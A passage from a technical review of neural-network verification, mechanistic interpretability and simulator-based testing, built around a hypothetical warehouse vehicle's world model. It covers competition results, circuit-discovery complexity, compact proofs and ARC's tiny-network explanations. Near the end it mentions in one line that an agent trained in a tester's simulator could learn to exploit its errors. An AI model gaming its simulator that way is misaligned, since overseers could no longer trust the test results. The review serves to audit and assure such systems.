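| cGAN | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | A generated image shows an obstacle at about the requested distance | 8 | 12 | 95.2% |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | The label of one image survives small changes to some or all of its values | 18 | 0 | 100% |

The number of parameters predicts the last column poorly. VGGNet16, an image classifier, has more than 1,800 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled all of VGGNet16's jobs and fewer than two thirds of the transformers' jobs. Transformers multiply internal values by one another, and these products are harder to bound than ReLUs. The largest TLL networks have 67 million parameters, but many of these are zeros, and the networks take only two inputs. The number of inputs doesn't predict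 the result either, since VGGNet16 has the most.

The percentages also depend on which jobs the proposers choose. For the transformers, they removed images that a simple method could already settle and images for which an attack found a counterexample. For VGGNet16, the jobs range from changing one pixel to changing the whole image. Figures from Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, show how large this effect can be. He ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about ordinary test images, with up to 1,000 seconds for each, and it left 5 per cent unsolved. He then picked 60 questions about the same six classifiers for the competition, favouring slow and unsolved ones. With an average limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN left 37 per cent of those unsolved.

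The tools can prove almost nothing about some network designs. One set of verification problems uses networks that recognise traffic signs and have between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters, most of which can only be +1 or −1. No tool proved any of the 45 properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them, and the other nine remain unresolved.

The competition also includes networks that Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen rewrote to be harder to verify without changing what they compute. Their program replaces units that are always active or always inactive with undecided ones. An auditor could in principle benefit from the reverse operation, but the competition doesn't test it.

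The properties proved for the largest networks in the table are narrow. Each VGGNet16 proof concerns one photograph. The MetaRoom jobs concern objects in a room seen by a moving camera, on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of these 100 jobs, but the camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. Even at 0.5 m/s, the warehouse vehicle travels 5 cm between two decisions, 5,000 times as far as the camera moves.

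### Proofs about behaviour over time

The smallest networks in the table are checked for the most ambitious properties. LSNC-ReLU comes closest in the competition to checking a model-based agent. One small network controls a drone that flies in two dimensions, and another has learned to approximate how the drone moves, which makes it in effect a tiny world model. A trained function V assigns a number to every state, somewhat like the energy of a ball in a bowl. If every step lowers V, the drone has to move towards its target. α,β-CROWN and one other tool settled all 80 jobs, while the next best settled 11 per cent.

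These proofs hold for the learned dynamics. If the real drone reacts to a gust of wind differently from the model, V may rise in a way the proof doesn't cover. The warehouse operator would have the same problem with any proof that uses the vehicle's world model in place of the real warehouse.

The cersyve jobs cover unlimited time by checking a single step. A small network marks some states as safe, and the verifier has to show that every marked state satisfies the rules and that one step from any marked state leads to another marked state. If both hold, an agent that starts in a marked state stays in marked states forever. But the check has to cover the entire state space, which has at most six dimensions in these jobs. Half of the 12 properties were false.

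The controllers in both sets react only to the current state, but the vehicle also has a memory, its recurrent state. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extends verification to agents with memory. It expresses properties in linear temporal logic, a language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". If a property covers a fixed number of steps, a verifier can in principle always determine whether it holds, provided the environment also follows piecewise-linear rules. The number of variables grows linearly with the number of steps, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

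A cheaper method carries bounds forward from one step to the next, and memory makes these bounds drift. In an example by Hosseini and colleagues, a network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and updates its memory z at every step by

z ← ReLU( ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z )

The first inner term is never larger than the second, so z starts at 0 and stays there. The interval bounds treat the two terms as unrelated and allow z to grow by 1 at every step. After 15 steps, they give a range from 0 to 15 for z, which is always 0. An exact method finds the right answer but takes much more computation.

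For properties without a time limit, Hosseini and colleagues prove that the problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can give the right answer in finite time for every such agent and property. Individual cases can still be solvable. For example, if the vehicle can return to exactly the same situation, including its memory, without reaching the loading bay, it can repeat that loop forever, so "it eventually reaches the bay" is false. To prove that a rule always holds, a verifier can look for a set of states that the agent never leaves, as in the cersyve jobs. For an agent with memory, that set has to cover the memory too, which makes it much harder to find.

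In *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters*, Maaz and Chan (2025) use a less detailed model to answer questions about probabilities. A Markov process moves at random among a list of states, and the chance of each move depends only on the current state. In their version, trained models calculate these chances from a description of the case, such as a patient's age or a machine's condition, and a verifier finds the worst result over all permitted descriptions.

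Suppose a vehicle is either working or broken down, and a trained model predicts a probability p that it breaks down in any given hour. The expected time until a breakdown is then 1/p hours. If a verifier proves that p never exceeds 0.0005 for any permitted load, the expected time under the model is at least 2,000 hours. With more states, the equations multiply unknown probabilities by unknown expected times, so the verifier has to solve a bilinear program, which is NP-hard in general. Maaz and Chan report solving these programs up to 100 times faster than existing software by first computing bounds on every quantity.

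An operator could use this to plan maintenance, or apply it to a rough model whose states are "aisle clear", "person near" and "stopped". The method needs a finite list of states, so it doesn't work on the vehicle's own latent state, which varies continuously. And if the trained model underestimates the chance of a breakdown, the 2,000-hour figure is wrong too.

### A claim about 105.8 million parameters

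*Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) reports that its verification system scales to a production-size network with 105.8 million parameters. The network plans logistics for the Airbus Beluga, a cargo aircraft, by assigning 821 jigs (frames that hold aircraft parts) to flights, racks and production schedules. The system first searches for a counterexample and calculates bounds only if the search fails. On ten sampled problems, it reported four as verified and found counterexamples for the other six, averaging 2.6 seconds per problem.

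Their formula requires the lowest possible score of the correct output to stay above the highest possible score of every other output. At face value, they have shown for four problems that changing each of the 23,840 inputs by up to 0.05 doesn't alter the winning output. But the formula has a single winner, and this network has 8,210 outputs, ten for each jig, so it isn't clear how the formula applies to a complete plan.

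Deshmukh and colleagues describe the result as showing that the network still satisfies its constraints when the problem changes, but a stable output can violate a constraint. If a jig becomes 5 per cent heavier and the network leaves it on the same flight, the output hasn't changed, but the aircraft may be overloaded. A proof that the network respects the weight limit would have to add up the weights.

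Two of the published figures are also hard to reconcile with the rest. In a test on handwritten digits, the share of verified images rises from 18 to 78 per cent as the allowed change grows from 0.01 to 0.08. The share should fall, because a network that withstands every large change also withstands every small one. The difference is far too large to come from drawing different samples of 512 images. The stated peak memory for the logistics network is 380 MB, but its parameters alone take up about 423 MB in the usual 32-bit format.

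Even if the result holds up, it rests on only ten problems, and four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between 12 and 74 per cent. VGGNet16, which has been in the competition since 2022, is larger, so the size isn't a record either. An operator who hears that somebody has verified a network with 100 million parameters should ask for the property file to see what was proved about it.

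### When "proved" is wrong

A proof usually treats the numbers in a network as exact, but computers round them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction first gives 1. The order of these steps depends on the processor and the software, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines, and both may differ from the exact output. Verifiers round too. PyRAT, which came third, is designed to account for rounding errors in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor.

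Rounding caused a problem for the competition's rules. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the stated conditions by a small amount, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another supplied an accepted counterexample to it. In 2026 the input had to meet its conditions exactly, and the organisers recalculated every output with one fixed version of the software. If the recalculated output missed its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got full points, but its counterexample did not count against a tool that had answered "proved".

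In a set of 50 jobs about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN earned points for 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, which accounts for all 50. Vibecheck and PyRAT each earned points for 17 counterexamples, so at least one property counted as both proved and refuted, presumably because the counterexample fell within the tolerance.

Rounding is easy to handle for the vehicle's speed. If the engineer proves a limit of 0.49 m/s, a tiny error can't push the command above 0.5 m/s. Rounding is harder to handle in the planner's choice, because when a braking plan and a fast plan have nearly equal scores, it can change which one the vehicle carries out. A proof would have to show that the braking plan's score is better by more than the largest possible rounding error.

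Ordinary programming errors probably cause more wrong answers than rounding does. Each penalised answer, whether a false proof or a faulty counterexample, took away as many points as 15 correct answers earned. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one. Agate, an early version of a new tool, had 955, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. α,β-CROWN had one, in a set of jobs whose designers had hidden counterexamples where the usual searches miss them.

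A false proof can also escape notice, because a reported proof counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 images, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT may be better at these tasks, but ten of its answers on other tasks were penalised. The people who proposed the vision transformer tasks removed most of the images with counterexamples, and they warn that the tasks may therefore not expose unsound tools.

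SobolBox can report "proved" without a proof. It samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs and reports "proved" if none of them breaks the rule. Its developer acknowledges that this method is unsound, but it earned full marks on the TLL jobs. An operator should therefore ask how a tool reached its result. NNV, for example, can switch to a statistical method on large networks, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

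### A verifier written with an AI coding tool

Vibecheck came second in both tracks, with 2,278.6 points to the winner's 2,344.0 in the main one. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It had no penalised answers. Their group's older verifier, nnenum, won the 2020 competition, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin note, and came eleventh this time. (Bak is also one of the authors of the competition report.)

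If capable verifiers take two months to build, a company with an unusual world model could have one made for its own type of network. It could also check every important proof with a second tool. The second check adds less assurance if both tools use the same published methods, as vibecheck and α,β-CROWN partly do, because a mistake in a method would affect both.

Even with cheaper tools, the underlying problem is still NP-hard, and somebody still has to write the property. Cheaper tools also make it more important to check the answers. A counterexample is still easy to confirm, but an operator who accepts "proved" may now be trusting many thousands of lines of code that no person has read closely. A verifier could instead write out its proof for a small, separate program to check. Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal for the competition, which doesn't require it yet.

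### What the warehouse operator could submit now

Few of the operator's questions can be written in a property file and checked with today's tools. Average prediction error has to be estimated by sampling, and good behaviour in unlisted situations can't be specified because there is no defined set of inputs. A complete decision by the planner can be written as a property, but it involves 7,500 copies of a large network, which is far larger than anything in the competition.

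A smaller question about the planner looks more promising. An engineer takes one latent state from the log, recorded with a person 1.8 m away, and keeps it fixed while varying only the speed and steering angle of the next command. The property to prove is that every command above 0.5 m/s leads to a lower predicted reward than braking. The check uses one copy of the dynamics network and one of the reward predictor, and with two inputs it resembles the TLL jobs more than the image jobs. α,β-CROWN accepts recurrent networks and many smooth activation functions, so the engineer could probably submit the network as it is.

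Memory needn't be an obstacle, but the engineer can't use the size of the network file to judge how much verification will need. The vehicle's 200 million parameters take up about 0.8 GB, and most tools in the competition ran on a graphics card with 24 GB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed 26.8 GB to calculate bounds for 2,048 inputs at a time on a network whose weights take up about 4 GB. Splitting the work between two cards reduced this to 13.5 GB on each.

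A counterexample would be very useful because it would be the exact command that the model overrates. A proof would cover only the model's own scores at one moment in the log. Covering a whole 15-step plan would take 30 inputs, two per step. Two tools settled all 1,080 jobs for the sentence classifiers, which also have 30 inputs, but each classifier is a tiny network that runs once, while the model would run 15 times in a row.

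The operator could also submit a separate person detector. In one set of jobs, a simplified version of the object detector YOLO has to keep finding the same object when every value in the image changes slightly. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 images. These images are 52 by 52 pixels, and the vehicle's images have six times as many values. The people who proposed the jobs had also replaced most of the original detector with a much smaller network and trained it to resist attacks, which the operator would probably have to do too.

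Current tools can prove a closed-loop property if the network is small enough. Suppose that a braking controller receives only the distance to the nearest person, the vehicle's speed and the person's speed, and that nobody walks faster than 1.5 m/s. The engineer marks every state from which the vehicle can still slow down in time, and the verifier checks that one step from a marked state always leads to another marked state. cersyve can handle a network of this size, with three inputs and a few thousand parameters. The proof would cover the small controller, so it would protect people in the warehouse only if that controller can overrule the planner.

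## Explaining what the network computes

The tools in the competition calculate with a network's parameters without considering what the parameters do. An engineer who knew how the vehicle's dynamics network computes a person's next position might be able to skip most of the cases a verifier has to search. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to get this kind of knowledge from a network's parameters and from its activations, the values its units take on a particular input. They have partly explained networks with billions of parameters, but have completely explained only very small ones.

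### Probes and what to compare them with

Probing takes the least effort of any method, and *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do it carefully. The paper examines a recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban well. In this version of the game, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network has no separate world model and no planner. It takes in the board, runs three rounds of computation and outputs a move.

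The researchers tested whether the network plans anyway by training probes on the 32 activations for one square in one layer. One probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another predicted from which side the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe had only 160 parameters, so it could hardly work out a plan by itself. The researchers also trained similar probes on the board instead of the activations. These did far worse, so much of the information about future moves came from the network's own computation.

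A result like this is evidence that, in the tested situations, the network contains information that predicts a quantity with a stated error. For the vehicle, the quantity might be the distance to the nearest person, and the probe would be compared with one of the same kind trained on the camera image. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that a large probe learned to find people by itself.

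A probe that finds nothing gives weaker evidence. The plans that Bush and colleagues read out often had flaws, such as one step missing from an otherwise complete path. And when a probe does find information, it can't show that the network uses it.

### Changing activations

To find out what the network uses, researchers change some activations and see how the output changes. Bush and colleagues altered the plan in the network's activations and could steer the agent into carrying it out. An engineer could run a similar test on the vehicle. The distance probe reads the distance along one direction in the latent state, so the engineer can shift a logged state along that direction until the probe reads 1.8 m instead of 4 m, then run the planner with its random draws fixed. If the planner now brakes, its choice depends on that part of the state. If it doesn't, either the distance doesn't affect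 the planner's choice or the probe reads it from numbers that the planner doesn't use.

This also works on large networks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) studied OpenVLA, a robot controller with 7 billion parameters. Because OpenVLA was developed from a language model, many of its internal units still promote particular words, which the researchers used as labels. They held 10 or 20 units associated with "fast" or "slow" at a fixed value and ran ten simulated tasks ten times each. The robot's hand moved 27.7 per cent further on average with the "fast" units than with the "slow" ones. The increase reached 148.5 per cent in some settings and was almost zero in the weakest comparison.

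Remarkably, this works in a network 35 times the size of the vehicle's. An auditor could use this result to claim that these units influence speed, but an average shift of 28 per cent cannot enforce a limit of 0.5 m/s. The labels also came from the model's vocabulary. The vehicle's world model has no vocabulary, so its engineers would have to find the relevant units with probes.

Results also depend on the value that replaces the original activation. Many researchers use zero, but if a unit is never at zero in normal operation, the experiment tests a network state that never occurs. Others use the unit's average value or copy its value from another input, which is called patching. Redundancy causes a different problem, because removing one component can have no effect if another does the same job.

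### Sparse features

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, since a network can represent more properties than it has units. Researchers try to separate these properties with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each latent state z as a sum of directions d from a long list:

z ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ

Training penalises both the error of this approximation and the size of the coefficients c, so most coefficients are zero for any given state. An engineer then looks at the recordings in which one coefficient is largest and tries to name what they have in common, for example "person on the left".

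An engineer using a probe has to know in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder might find a feature nobody had thought of, such as one for reflections on a wet floor. Häon and colleagues decided against sparse autoencoders for their robots because the method needs a lot of data and its results vary with the data.

An auditor who has such a list can claim that certain directions are active in certain situations. Claiming that the list is complete is much harder, because the sum of the listed directions only approximates the latent state and the remainder has no labels. The engineer can measure how much the remainder matters by deleting it and counting how many of the planner's decisions change, but that count holds only for the tested scenes.

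### More than one circuit

A circuit is a part of the network that reproduces a chosen behaviour while the engineer holds everything else at fixed values. The usual way to find one is to start with the whole network and remove components one at a time, putting back any whose removal pushes the output outside a set tolerance.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a toy network to show what can go wrong. The network has two on-off inputs, a and b, and six components. It combines the components' outputs by XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1.

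| Component | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | b |
| 2 and 3 | a |
| 4 and 5 | a XOR b |
| 6 | always 0 |

Components 2 and 3 cancel, and so do 4 and 5, so the network outputs b. Component 1 alone also outputs b, and so do components 2 and 4 together, because the two copies of a cancel. These two circuits share no components, yet each reproduces the network's output exactly. The search can also get stuck at components 1, 2 and 3, because removing any one of them changes the output, although removing 2 and 3 together wouldn't.

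Real networks have the same problem. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that different analyses can find different circuits for the same behaviour of a language model, and calls this perhaps the greatest challenge for the method. So if the vehicle's builder presents a circuit for braking near people, the operator should ask whether another part of the network can also control the speed.

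### How hard it is to find a circuit

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) work out how hard such questions are for ordinary multilayer networks. They use the same complexity classes as Barceló and colleagues, who asked about a network's inputs instead of its internal parts.

| Question | For one known input | For every input |
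|---|---|---|
| Can some k neurons reproduce the output on their own? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs but not to another? | Fast | Open |
| Which circuit works and contains at least one neuron it can't do without? | Fast | Open |

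The first three questions remain hard even when the network is shallow, and for the first two, even finding an approximately smallest set of neurons is hard. Like the verification results, these are worst-case results, and a trained network may be easier, but Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this.

The question in the last row can be answered quickly for a single input. An engineer puts the neurons in any order and removes them from the front. The network works with none removed and fails with all removed, so at some point removing one more neuron breaks it. A binary search finds such a point in about 20 tests for a network with a million neurons. That neuron and the ones after it form a working circuit. Many of them may be useless, but the engineer knows that the circuit needs that one. Adolfi and colleagues suspect that popular automated methods tend to find circuits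 of this kind, which would explain why the circuits often fail on inputs outside the test set.

Newer methods try to reduce the computation the search needs. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses no interventions, and its computation grows with roughly the square of the number of places it examines in the network. Using less computation doesn't by itself make the circuit more trustworthy on new inputs.

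### Circuits with a proof

Hadad and colleagues join the network and the candidate circuit into one network with a shared input, then use α,β-CROWN to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a tolerance δ for every image within a set distance of the examples. They remove a component only if the proof still succeeds without it. The table compares this method with a search that only tests sampled images. All the proven circuits agree with the network over the whole region, and the "match" column gives the share of circuits found by sampling that also do.

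| Images | Components, by sampling | Match over the region | Time | Components, with proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Small photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

The proven circuits are only slightly larger than the others, but finding them took thousands of times as long.

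An operator could use such a circuit to prove something about the vehicle. Suppose the circuit's output never exceeds 0.45 m/s in some region of inputs and differs from the full network's by at most 0.05 m/s. Then the full network's output never exceeds 0.5 m/s in that region. This saves less work than it appears to, because the verifier already had to handle the full network to prove that the two outputs are that close. The circuit is useful mainly when there are several things to prove about the same region.

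### Turning an explanation into a proof

An explanation can also shorten the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) were the first to test this idea, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the transformers are right 99.92 per cent of the time.

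They found that the network gives each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in size. It then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so the largest number dominates the output.

A proof that doesn't use the explanation has to run the network on all 16.8 million possible sequences. A proof that uses part of it can check far fewer, because the network forms a weighted average and so only sequences with at most three different numbers need checking. The shortest proofs check only pairs of numbers and bound everything else. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, and the table shows four of them.

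| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| All sequences | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers, with careful bounds | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Pairs of numbers, with simple bounds | about 2 million | 34.9% |

All four proofs are correct and concern the same networks. Checking only three different numbers makes the proof about four million times shorter and loses less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof further makes the loss grow quickly.

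The simple bounds do badly because, like interval bounds, they can use different values of the same variable in different terms. For example, a proof that needs the smallest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z) may minimize each term separately, using one value of y for f and another for g, which can't happen in the network. The careful version first averages g over z for each y and adds that average to f, so that only the difference between g and its average needs a separate bound.

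Gross and colleagues also compared proofs of the same length and found that the guarantee was better when the network's weights followed the simple rule more closely. In the group with the clearest trend, closeness to the rule accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations from any source. This is attractive to an operator because a builder's explanation can sound convincing and still be wrong, while a weak guarantee is easy to see.

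The main obstacle is structureless noise, Gross and colleagues' term for the small leftovers in the parameters that no rule describes. A proof has to assume that these leftovers combine in the worst possible way. When the researchers simplified several of the network's tables of weights separately, the proven limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors stay small. If so, the vehicle's model would be even harder to verify, because the transformers they studied have a single layer and the vehicle's model runs 15 times in a row.

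### Estimates instead of guarantees

One way around the noise is to give up the guarantee and use the explanation to estimate the network's performance as accurately as possible. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped to fund the work on compact proofs, is trying this. In January 2026 it released a collection of tiny networks to practise on, with 8 to 1,408 parameters. *AlgZoo*, the post that introduces them, treats an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate of its performance, meaning one deduced from the network's structure and parameters rather than generalised from sample runs. For a network that picks one of ten positions, a very crude mechanistic estimate of its accuracy is 10 per cent, because there are ten positions to choose from.

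ARC tests these estimates in two ways. One is accuracy per unit of computing. The estimate competes against random sampling, which is hard to beat. If the true accuracy is p, the expected squared error after N random runs is

p(1 − p) / N

If a network's accuracy is 95.3 per cent, estimating it from 10,000 runs gives a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points, and a laptop can do those runs on a tiny network in well under a second. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method, given suitable advice about the network, does at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computing. An estimate could be close by luck, so the researchers average the error over many slightly altered copies of the network.

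Surprise accounting is a stricter test that measures surprise in bits. An event with a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ counts as k bits, so ten coins that all land heads count as 10. The researchers add the surprise of the facts that an explanation relies on to the surprise that remains about the network's accuracy, given the explanation. They call the network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the parameters. An explanation that is a very long list of cases fails this test, because each case adds its own surprise.

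### The network with ten parameters

The networks that ARC has studied longest read a series of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest. The smallest network reads just two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so its task is to output the position of the smaller one. It has two hidden units, with two parameters for the input, four for the memory and four for the output.

ARC's hand-built version of this network is the easiest to follow. After both numbers, its two hidden units contain

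ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

The score for the first position is the first unit minus the second, which equals x₁ − x₀, and the score for the second position is the negative of that. This version never makes a mistake. For example, when the inputs are 3 and 5, the units contain 2 and 0, the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the first position.

The trained network has parameters with the same signs but less tidy values. The difference between its two scores is

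a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which hidden units are active. On a graph with the two inputs as axes, this gives six regions that meet at the centre like slices of a pie. In four of them, the network is always right. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ would have to be equal for a perfect result, and they differ by about 1 part in 2,048. The line at which the network changes its answer therefore tilts slightly away from the correct line, x₀ = x₁, and the network errs only between the two.

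The test inputs are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, so every direction on the graph is equally likely. The error rate is therefore the share of the full circle that lies between the lines. That share is 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. A few calculations gave a result that would otherwise have taken tens of thousands of random runs.

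The surprise adds up to about 40 bits. Checking the signs of the ten parameters, and whether each of the four memory parameters is larger than 1 in absolute value, accounts for 14 bits. Comparing a₀ with a₁ in the four easy regions adds 4, and the two near-equalities add 11 each. ARC thinks training plausibly had to apply about this much selection, and considers the network fully understood.

### From 32 parameters to 432

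The next network has four hidden units and 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. Even for a network this small, checking every region would take too long to count as an explanation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. Their estimate roughly matches sampling, and ARC thinks it "more-or-less" understands the network, though it is less sure than before. The analysis also led to a hand-built version that is 99.99 per cent accurate.

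The researchers got stuck on the network with 432 parameters, which has 16 hidden units, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time, but they found out what several of its units do. Units 2 and 4 work as a pair. Unit 2 stores the largest number before the latest one (or zero, if all were negative), and unit 4 stores how far the latest number exceeds it (or zero, if it doesn't). After the inputs 1, 4 and 2, unit 2 contains 4 and unit 4 contains 0. Their sum is the largest number so far. Units 1, 6 and 7 build on this pair. Units 1 and 6 each track the largest number with one position left out, which is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest.

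The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden units, that is right 99 per cent of the time. But most of the trained network's other 11 units have dense connections, and the researchers couldn't match them to parts of the hand-built network. The descriptions of the five units are also approximate, and the errors matter more as the units get more complicated. ARC therefore has no estimate of the accuracy that can compete with sampling. It says that such an estimate would be a major research breakthrough, and has made finding one an open challenge.

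Two readers attempted the challenge in replies to the post. The first found that four units closely follow a simple combination of the largest number so far, the second largest, and the time since the largest appeared. The second set all inputs except the two largest to zero and found that the network then made no mistakes, while removing almost any unit severely damaged its performance. They also described how the final activations encode the position of the second largest number. Another participant thought this was getting close to an estimate, but said the argument would have to derive such relationships from the parameters instead of observing them in runs. The second reader then reported that the pattern of active units is fairly stable after a large input, so one linear calculation can replace a chain of steps. Neither reader estimated the network's accuracy in their replies.

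The vehicle's model has about 460,000 times as many parameters as this network. Its operator can measure ordinary accuracy by sampling. A mechanistic estimate would be far more useful for rare failures, because sampling needs an enormous number of runs to find even one. ARC names estimating low probabilities as an intended application.

### Planning without a planner

The Sokoban network is much larger than ARC's, but researchers have still worked out a good part of its method. Bush and colleagues observed that it forms plans internally by extending several paths at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path led nowhere, the network replaced it with a longer one.

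*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) identifies some of the parts that do this in another recurrent network for Sokoban. Certain channels of the network's memory, called path channels, store future moves. Small tables of weights between these channels encode how each move changes a position, and they extend the paths step by step. When a path meets an obstacle, a negative value appears and travels back along it, erasing the last few steps and letting another path take over.

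Taufeeque and colleagues describe those tables as part of a learned model of how moves change the game, although nobody designed the network to have one. So a policy network may predict and plan even if its builder never gave it a world model. The explanation also relies heavily on a convenient layout. In the network that Bush and colleagues studied, the memory has the same 8 by 8 grid as the board, so they knew where to look for each square. The vehicle's latent state has no grid that matches the warehouse.

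### How much explanation an auditor needs

ARC thinks researchers have worked too little on fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partly understanding very complex ones. If networks with a few hundred parameters are still a serious challenge, researchers are not ready to explain networks with billions.

A partial explanation is often enough for an operator. The warehouse has one firm rule, about speed and distance, and it doesn't matter how the vehicle recognises a pallet. Partial explanations are also useful for exposing faults. If an intervention shows that the planner ignores a person whom the latent state places behind a rack, that alone is enough reason to keep the vehicle off the floor. Approving the vehicle is harder, because the unexplained part may contain a fault. Partial explanations are therefore probably most useful for deciding which situations to test.

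*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* makes a more optimistic case for full explanations, at least of world models, in future systems far more capable than a warehouse vehicle. It gives two main reasons. First, useful concepts are features of the world, so different learners should arrive at similar ones, including ones people already use. Second, many parts of an agent have to read the world model, so it has to store its contents in a consistent format. An engineer who worked out that format could then read the whole model at once, and even discard the rest of the agent and train a new policy on the model. The essay predicts that an agent's rules of thumb will not be organized this way, so engineers would have to decipher them one by one.

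The vehicle fits the argument about formats quite well, since its dynamics network, reward and value predictors, and decoder all read the same latent state. But a format that suits four networks may not be readable to people. According to the essay, current models also don't seem to keep what they know in one place, and its case for a unified world model is mostly theoretical. When researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it described the tower as being there but didn't mention it when the subject was Rome. Even a perfectly readable world model can be wrong about the world, and latent rollout consistency is meant to detect such errors.

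Larger networks are not always harder to explain. In *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained 475 small transformers to sort six or eight numbers by swapping neighbours. They varied the embedding dimension, the length of the vector that represents each number, from 2 to 128. Short vectors were enough for high accuracy, but with longer ones a ranking of the numbers became clearer in the network's attention weights, even after accuracy had stopped rising. In networks that sort six numbers, the ranking had 87 per cent of pairs in the right order (chance is 50 per cent) once the vectors had about 30 entries, and it hardly improved beyond that length.

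The result comes from one simple task, and a wider representation doesn't always help. The widened world2vec, for example, had lower retrieval scores. Even the cleaner networks only roughly follow the rule Bhalla and colleagues propose, which is to swap the two neighbours with the largest gap in the internal ranking. Among networks that sort almost perfectly, the rule predicted the actual swap 76 to 77 per cent of the time, so an auditor relying on it would be wrong about nearly one move in four.

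## Testing the agent inside a learned simulator

An engineer who finds that the vehicle's planner ignores people behind racks may have hundreds of other situations to test. Staging them all in the warehouse would be slow, and some would endanger workers. The engineer can instead train a second world model as a simulator and run the vehicle inside it. The simulator takes the vehicle's commands and returns the next camera image.

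The simulator has to be a different model from the vehicle's own. If the vehicle's world model never learned that forklifts reverse out of a certain bay, they won't do so in a test inside that model. A simulator trained on the same recordings would probably share the gap, so the tester also needs other recordings. The builder shouldn't train the vehicle in the tester's simulator, because the vehicle could then learn to exploit the simulator's errors, as the Doom agent did.

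### From the warehouse to the simulator and back

The tester first chooses the scope, for example the speed rule in one building, over eight-hour shifts, with people who walk no faster than 1.5 m/s. The scope determines what the simulator must contain. The tester can leave out a yard that the vehicle never enters or sees, but must include the forklifts that cross the vehicle's aisles.

The next step is to build the simulator. Engineers already know how the vehicle responds to its motors, so a few equations can cover that part. The simulator has to learn how people move and what the camera would record.

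The tester then checks the simulator against recordings not used to train it, by feeding in the recorded commands and comparing the generated images with the real ones. A generated person may look right to a reviewer even though the vehicle's encoder places them half a metre too far away. The vehicle will then brake too late in the simulator but not in the warehouse. The tester should therefore also pass the real and generated images through the encoder and compare the distances that a probe reads from the two latent states.

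After that, the tester can run the vehicle in the simulator or prove something about its behavior there. Running ten thousand simulated shifts gives an estimate of how often the vehicle breaks the rule in the simulator. A proof covers every run the simulator permits, including those that sampling would miss, but the verifier then has to analyze the simulator as well as the vehicle.

The last step is to argue that the result also holds in the warehouse. Verifiers don't provide this argument, and it is the weakest step in most applications of the method.

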